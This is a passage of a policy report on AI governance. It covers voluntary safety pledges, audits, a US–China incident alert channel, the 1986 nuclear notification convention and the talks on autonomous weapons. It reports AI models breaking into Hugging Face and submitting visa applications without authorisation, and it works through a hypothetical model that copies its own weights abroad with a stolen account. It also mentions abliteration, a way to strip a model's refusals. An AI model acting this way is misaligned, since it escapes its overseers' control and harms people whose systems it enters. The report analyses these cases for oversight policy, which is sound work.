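| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Nearly 50 governments, and the EU | Transparent, robust and accountable AI that respects human rights | None | The OECD reports on national policies |
| White House commitments | July 2023, with later joiners | 16 companies | Test models before release, protect weights, report abilities and limits, label AI content | None; to last until similar regulation takes effect | None |
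| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | G7 governments; companies take part by choice | Eleven actions, including testing, incident reporting and security | None | Companies' own reports, which the OECD publishes |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back a model that can't be kept below them | February 2025 for the framework | Outsiders can read the frameworks |
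| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | About 90 states and international organisations, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI, cooperation on security, voluntary measures by industry | None | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, internal monitoring, outside audits, board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors that the companies hire, and board committees |
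| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the later list | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, shared warnings | None | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

Of these texts, the New Delhi Declaration has the most signatories and puts very little pressure on developers. MeriTalk notes that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories, dealt heavily with safety, while the New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". That emphasis suited the United States. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American message at the summit as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

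### The White House Accord

President Trump published the Accord on the day he hosted technology executives at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his term for AI in general. The signers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up internal controls, monitors them itself, brings in independent auditors and has its board oversee all three. Banks use a similar structure for financial risk. The layers can catch careless errors because several groups check the work, but the company employs or pays all of them.

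The Accord originally had no deadlines, but officials from the government's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", agreed on some with the six companies on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

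The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's models had done this in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. In October the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman whom Gold (2026) cites in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

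The order of the deadlines is awkward because companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A board committee that meets on 31 January might be reviewing standards issued only the day before. An auditor could use the first month to learn how the company works, but could hardly test the controls in that time. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

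The word "internal" also suggests that each company will write its own standards. One company might treat any unauthorised login by a model as a failure, while another might count only logins that cause damage. Both could pass an audit after the same incident. Outsiders would learn little from the results unless the companies published their standards.

Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. But since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a public board has set the standards for those audits and inspected the firms that conduct them. The Accord's timetable includes nothing comparable. The risk has already appeared under New York's hiring law, where some employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. A related problem is that an auditor can examine only what the company agrees to show, as when Anthropic decided to drop a check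 that METR had planned.

The Accord is voluntary. If a signer missed a deadline, the government could embarrass it, and the FTC might have a case if the company had told the public that it complied. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson would at least know about the breach, because he is a vice chair of the task force.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn,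 Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The states and companies that did not sign the Paris Call matter more than those that did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks* that the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Nvidia and xAI are also not signatories, so OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that have signed both the Accord and the Paris Call.

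Developers make their firmest promise on shutdown, committing to mechanisms that can stop any model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This partly fills a gap in national laws, which cover internal use poorly. However, the mechanisms can't shut down stolen or downloaded copies of a model. For open models, signers only "acknowledge" the danger of removing safeguards, including by abliteration, a method that uses little compute to alter a model so that it stops refusing requests.

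The commitment to outside testing is worded much more weakly. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practices. The signers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds no requirements in countries without such standards.

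Governments also agreed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, a health ministry in Sierra Leone could compare models without building its own laboratory.

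The Paris Call sets no deadlines for any of this and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. It cites the Seoul commitments but is weaker on risk limits, because Seoul's signatories agreed to define thresholds and to hold back a model that exceeded them. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, a late change that is missing from the Canadian version and points towards more checking. It does not specify who would verify what.

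### Studies of compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence that the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company's weights are easy to steal, because the researchers could grade only public information and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The researchers recommended that companies disclose, in a form that others can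 verify, how they meet each commitment.

Even a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior, because the company may already have been doing what it pledged. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts adversarially test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed the commitments.

The Seoul commitments produced more visible results. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, out of 20 signers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded those twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks lacked numerical limits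 on acceptable risk and clear points at which development would pause.

These grades are for written plans, and a company may behave better or worse than its plan suggests. The standard is also demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to measure how reactors fail. But the missing pause points are a serious weakness, because the signers at Seoul had specifically promised to explain when they would stop.

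The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, assesses companies' conduct more broadly. In December 2025 its panel of experts graded eight developers and gave none higher than a C+.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that pledges without checks may not change how companies behave. American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and may have done so more slowly. At the time, the programme had neither outside inspections nor penalties. The industry later added independent certification.

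### Companies that loosen their own rules

A company can also avoid breaking a voluntary commitment by revising it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce any such change.

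In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development. In return, it committed to publishing regular risk reports, through which outsiders learned of the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one company might do little for safety if its rivals continued. But the same reasoning applies to nearly every promise a company makes alone that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A joint pledge reduces the problem only if the main rivals sign it, and no Chinese developer has signed either of the autumn's texts.

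### Do pledges delay law or supply its text?

Critics of voluntary commitments argue that they let governments appear to act and give companies a reason to oppose legislation. The 2023 White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered much the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned part of the testing pledge into a reporting duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

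Critics can also point to the terms of the Accord, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force that oversees it is meant to prevent overregulation, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and the same administration has set out to challenge state AI laws in court. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding. The task force has 120 days from early October to report, so its view should be clearer by February.

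Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that legislators need practical experience to draw on. A pledge lets companies try out a duty and shows what compliance costs, which makes it harder for them to claim later that the duty is impossible to meet.

The duty to publish a safety framework is a good test of both arguments because it began as a pledge and became law. Companies accepted it at Seoul in May 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 sixteen months later, in September 2025. That is fast for legislation and even faster compared with treaties. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing in part that it would formalise what leading developers already did.

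The idea of a written safety protocol did not come only from the pledge. SB 1047, a California bill introduced before the Seoul summit, would have required one and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. His objection is not evidence that voluntary pledges led to the veto.

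Critics of SB 53 have a better argument when they compare it with the Seoul commitments and SB 1047. Seoul's signers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and SB 1047 had its own rule against dangerous releases. SB 53 made the promise to publish a framework a legal requirement, but it includes neither of these restrictions.

Even so, the statute requires large developers to keep publishing a framework and penalizes those that don't follow their own. A company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, as with any other material change.

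For this duty, the pledge probably helped supply the law's text and didn't delay it. It may also have limited the law's content, since the rules that passed were ones companies could already accept. A government that wants to impose a duty to stop will have to write it without much help from company frameworks.

### People subject to automated decisions

These texts offer very little to borrowers and benefit claimants. The OECD principles come closest to helping them. Since 2019, the principles have called for information that enables people adversely affected by an AI system to challenge the result, even if the decision was not solely automated. The principles don't mention human review or provide a procedure for making the challenge.

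The 2023 White House commitments included research on bias, discrimination and privacy, which might improve a scoring system but would not give rejected applicants the reasons for their rejection. The Seoul commitments deal with severe risks. The Paris Call has no provision on decisions about individuals, and the Accord's deadlines all concern how a company controls its own models.

The companies that signed these pledges are also generally not the ones that make automated decisions about people. A lender that buys a scoring system from a specialist vendor may never deal with OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither the lender nor the vendor has promised anything. If the lender's website falsely claims that a person reviews every refusal, a consumer protection agency could treat the claim as deception, which might help a refused applicant more than any of the pledges.

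## Agreements to warn other states of serious incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, the first such arrangement between the two countries that build most frontier models. The Paris Call also includes a promise of shared alerts, and Guterres has asked for openness about near misses. Such an agreement requires less of a government than a treaty on testing or training would, since the government only has to tell others when something has gone wrong. But the United States and China have published almost nothing about how their channel will work.

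### What an alert agreement has to settle

The hardest part is defining an incident. If the definition covers only models that have already injured someone, warnings will be rare and late. If it covers any unexpected behaviour, officials will receive thousands of reports and stop reading them.

Existing definitions of an incident vary in scope. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". California's SB 53 has a much narrower definition, under which the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

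The agreement must also establish who reports. Companies usually learn of an incident first, so a promise between governments does little unless national law requires companies to tell their own government. Each government needs an office that can be reached at any hour and a deadline for passing on warnings. It also needs to know how other governments may use the information, because details that help a hospital defend itself can also help an attacker.

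Finally, a government may stay silent about an incident. One solution is in the International Health Regulations, which govern disease outbreaks. The World Health Organization can follow up unofficial reports of an outbreak, and the government concerned must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

### The agreement of September 2026

The idea of official talks predates the channel. Fudan University traces the talks to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in May 2024. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed on gov.cn.

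US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal concerned incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

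Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both English texts, which match closely:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
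| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The agreement to open a channel is therefore well documented on both sides. The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". Xinhua's Chinese version of the list adds a separate agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list does not connect this memorandum to AI.

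Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the kinds of notification each side would give were also unclear. By mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

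The governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, told Chinese state radio that the dialogue would give global AI governance a "twin-engine" lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A channel that only carries warnings could continue despite this disagreement, but the governments probably couldn't turn it into a set of common rules.

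### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting has one sentence from Xi on AI risk. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In the same account, Trump named superintelligence as one of several areas for cooperation. The account does not mention military decisions or the alert channel.

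The military part comes from Bessent, who described it on the American television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

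Those two phrases describe different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part every time a ship's defences shot down a drone. The second would let the defences fire without anyone taking part, as long as shooting down a drone wasn't considered a major action. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean choosing each target or just switching the system on.

China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version since. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote that neither side had explained how the understanding would work, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's version, but it is general enough to apply to civilian AI, such as chatbots, as well. An earlier understanding is better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use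 nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

It is also unclear whether the round of dialogue due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions one. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments have quickly agreed on a detailed warning system before. Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive particles on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials pressed the Soviet government, which admitted the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

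Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect. The negotiators could also draw on guidelines on the same subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, had published in 1985.

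The duty to notify arises when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. It covers all reactors, as well as fuel plants, waste sites and transport. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily.

The state must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then promptly provide any information it has on the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken. Other states can use this information freely unless the sender marks it as confidential. Each party must keep a contact point open around the clock. There is no penalty for failing to notify, although other parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International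 Court of Justice unless a party to the dispute has opted out.

More than 120 states, including the United States and China, have joined the convention. Its record is mixed. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the accident in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that Japan had given it too little warning before releasing contaminated water into the sea.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied responsibility. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone, but the case shows that a state can fail to report an accident even after others have detected signs of it.

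Other states can detect a radioactive release even if the government responsible doesn't report it, because the material drifts across borders and instruments can identify it at tiny concentrations. The mixture of isotopes helps scientists work out what kind of facility released it and when, and wind records help them narrow down where it came from. A copied AI model leaves no comparable trace. On a network it looks like any other large encrypted file, and if it breaks into a hospital, the attack may look like the work of an ordinary criminal. The EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI chose to write about it.

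### A model copies itself to servers abroad

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and the model uses a stolen account to copy its own weights to rented servers in China and Brazil. A connection of ten gigabits a second can move one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. The company's staff notice two days later. Nobody has been hurt, but the copies may be running.

The US government might not hear about a serious incident. Under California's SB 53, a company need not report to the state if nobody has been injured, unless, for instance, the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice is stricter, giving signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights. But the AI Act may not apply to a model that the company has never put on the market.

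If the US government does find out, the public texts on the channel leave most of its next questions open.

| Question | How the 1986 convention answers it for radiation | Public answer for the US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count before anyone is harmed? | Yes, if a release that could matter abroad is likely | None |
| Who sends and receives the warning? | Contact points that each state names, and the IAEA | None |
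| How fast? | "Forthwith" | "Prompt", according to Bessent, with no published deadline |
| What must the warning contain? | A list of items, with updates | None |
| What may China do with the information? | Use it freely, unless the sender marks it confidential | None |
| What if the United States stays silent? | Others can ask for details and start a dispute | None |
| Does Brazil get a warning? | Yes, directly or through the IAEA | No, because the channel has only two members |

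A useful warning wouldn't have to reveal how the model works. The company could supply the servers' addresses, the name on the stolen account and a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which is a short code that a cloud provider can use to search for an exact copy. The fingerprint would no longer match if the model, or someone else, had changed even one digit of the weights, so China's government might need more information as the search went on.

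### Reasons to warn a rival and reasons not to

The best reason to send the warning is to avoid blame for an attack. If the copied model broke into a Chinese power company, investigators in Beijing would trace it to an American laboratory and might conclude that the US government was behind it. Bessent has said that the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to a commentary in the Chinese outlet China Economic Net, cooperation should also reduce misjudgements and help with sudden hazards. A warning may also be the only way to get the copies deleted, because American officials have no authority over servers in China.

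Rival states have previously agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

There are also strong reasons to hide the incident. Warning China would reveal where to find the weights of an unreleased American model, and Chinese officials could keep a copy before shutting the servers down. The company would also face embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits. A government can usually hide a radiation accident for a few days at most, but an AI incident may never be discovered.

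Mistrust adds to the problem. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. An official who believes that will wonder whether a Chinese warning is a trick or a request for details is espionage. Keeping chip controls out of the talks should help a little, since neither side would have to settle that dispute before sending an alert.

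The two governments will probably share warnings about criminals or models that are already attacking both countries. They are least likely to share warnings about failures inside a laboratory, which could give the other side the most time to prepare. An exercise with an invented incident would be an inexpensive way to start, and the IAEA already runs such exercises with its own contact points. It would reveal no company's secrets, and officials would have to decide who takes a warning call.

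### Reporting harm from automated decisions

Nothing published about the channel suggests that it would carry news of a faulty scoring system. A hotline between two governments would be a poor tool for that, because these errors seldom need a response within hours and news of them needs to reach regulators in every country where lenders or agencies use the same software.

The OECD's definition of an incident is a reasonable starting point because it includes violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental and labour rights. It also allows a series of events to count as one incident. Suppose a vendor's software mixes up people who share a name, and lenders in twelve countries together use it on two million loan applications a year. An error rate of 0.5% would affect 10,000 people. No single refused loan would look serious, so a reporting rule would need a threshold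 based on both how many people the fault affects and how badly it harms each one.

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. A shared format would let a regulator in Kenya recognise a fault that one in Portugal had already described, but someone has to notice the fault first. The OECD's public incident monitor relies on news articles, and journalists rarely write about a single refused loan. Operators may not know that their system is wrong, or may choose not to check. A reporting system would therefore have to accept reports from applicants, unions, ombudsmen and courts, and someone would have to compare them.

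It would also need to cover simple software like Robodebt's, which the OECD and Council of Europe definitions of AI probably leave out. A false debt does a person the same harm whether or not the software behind it counts as AI.

EU law contains part of such a system. Once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require providers to tell national regulators about serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A model for the international step is Safety Gate, a consumer safety network. National authorities in Europe already use it to alert one another to dangerous products such as toys and chargers, so that a fault found in one country can lead to a recall in the others. A similar network for scoring software could warn other countries about the fault in the name-matching system, but regulators would still need the power to make lenders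 reopen the 10,000 refusals.

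## Earlier attempts: autonomous weapons and cyber operations

Governments have been trying to agree on norms for cyber operations (attacks and spying through computer networks) since 1998, and for weapons that choose their own targets since 2013. Like frontier AI, both technologies change quickly and are dominated by a few powerful states. The weapons talks have not produced a treaty. The cyber talks produced eleven voluntary norms that the whole UN General Assembly endorsed, but governments kept attacking one another's power grids and public services.

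### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon or hazard and binds only the states that accept it. In 1995 the parties agreed to a protocol against blinding lasers before any army had used them. They last set new limits on a weapon in 1996, for land mines.

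The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In November 2013 they agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party despite its name.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These confirm that international humanitarian law, including its ban on attacking civilians, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for using the weapons because accountability can't pass to a machine, and states should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. The principles don't prohibit any weapon. An army could let a drone choose whom to kill and still follow them, provided that the attack was otherwise lawful and a commander was accountable for it.

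Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to open negotiations at the review conference of December 2021, but the conference did not agree to open them. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that two weeks before it, the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents.

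Two years later the parties asked the experts to meet for ten days a year until 2026 and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The month before, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called for a finished treaty by 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had settled for the least they could all accept.

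### Prohibited and regulated weapons

From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a draft known as the rolling text. Under its two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, such as those whose effects nobody can predict or control, and regulate the rest through limits on targets, area and duration. A warship's missile defence system that fires only at incoming rockets would be regulated.

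The version that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 is much weaker. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that under this version, states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, set suitable limits on an operation's targets, duration and area, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias. But the ICRC pointed out that the experts had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibition and had mostly restated general law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not included in the final text.

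As in data protection law, a token human role may be enough to avoid the rules. The text excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike. If software proposes 200 targets in an hour and an officer approves each one, the officer has 18 seconds per target and may simply agree every time. A government could still argue that a person made the decisions.

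### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, so supporters of a treaty have also worked there since 2023. The table gives the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, and the totals differ slightly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
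| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second set up two days of consultations in New York. The resolution of October 2026 urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Few governments have voted against these resolutions, although the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, has since joined them. China abstained in 2026.

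### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three competing plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed two years, and the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
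|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | "Instrument" of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that delegates continued in informal sessions to get round the veto. The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

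By midweek the campaign had published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. Some of that support was weak. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that France and Germany had joined an October call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate. But at the conference, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

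The Norwegian disarmament specialist Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the draft's wording weakened. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and used "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a closed meeting considered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

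At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, negotiators announced a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted rules had given way because they feared leaving with nothing.

Under the decision, the experts will write a document on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how to implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. They meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. In their 2028 report, they must recommend whether the parties should adopt the result of their work as a binding protocol.

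The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That is defensible compared with the previous mandate, under which the experts collected elements and had no instrument to draft. But the experts must again agree by consensus, and so must the parties who receive their report, which gives Russia and the United States two more chances to block a treaty. Even if the parties adopted a protocol in November 2028, it could not enter into force before May 2029, because a CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it.

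### The objectors' reasons

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can make war safer for civilians when armed forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The State Department also told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate because states still disagreed on basics. According to the magazine, the United States feared that a treaty would hamper life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it.

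Russia also holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Türkiye's delegate told the experts in September that references to human control in their text should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control", according to a UN transcript. Japan argued in 2024 that rules are effective only if the countries with advanced technology take part. It said that agreeing on the rules by consensus was therefore essential in a dangerous region. If Japan joined a protocol that China, North Korea and Russia refused, it would accept limits that those neighbours had not.

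The claim about civilian safety is a good argument against banning all autonomy, because a munition that breaks off its attack when it detects a school bus could spare lives. But the two-tier approach would leave such a weapon legal, so the claim is a weak argument against it. The point about revision is stronger, since the CCW's parties also change its protocols by consensus. They could, though, put technical limits in an annex and agree in advance on an easier way to update it.

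The two sides of the debate over whether existing law is enough are partly addressing different questions. A commander who knowingly sends an uncontrollable weapon into a market breaks the law today. The ICRC worries that the commander may not know what the weapon will do, and that general rules written for human judgement don't settle how predictable it has to be. Repeating those rules in a new document would not answer that question.

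Japan's worry is harder to address. Autonomous functions are already spreading, and The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) mentions media reports of the first fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. On the conference's last scheduled day, Bessent described a US–China understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but the United States still did not accept binding rules.

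### Leaving the forum: land mines and cluster munitions

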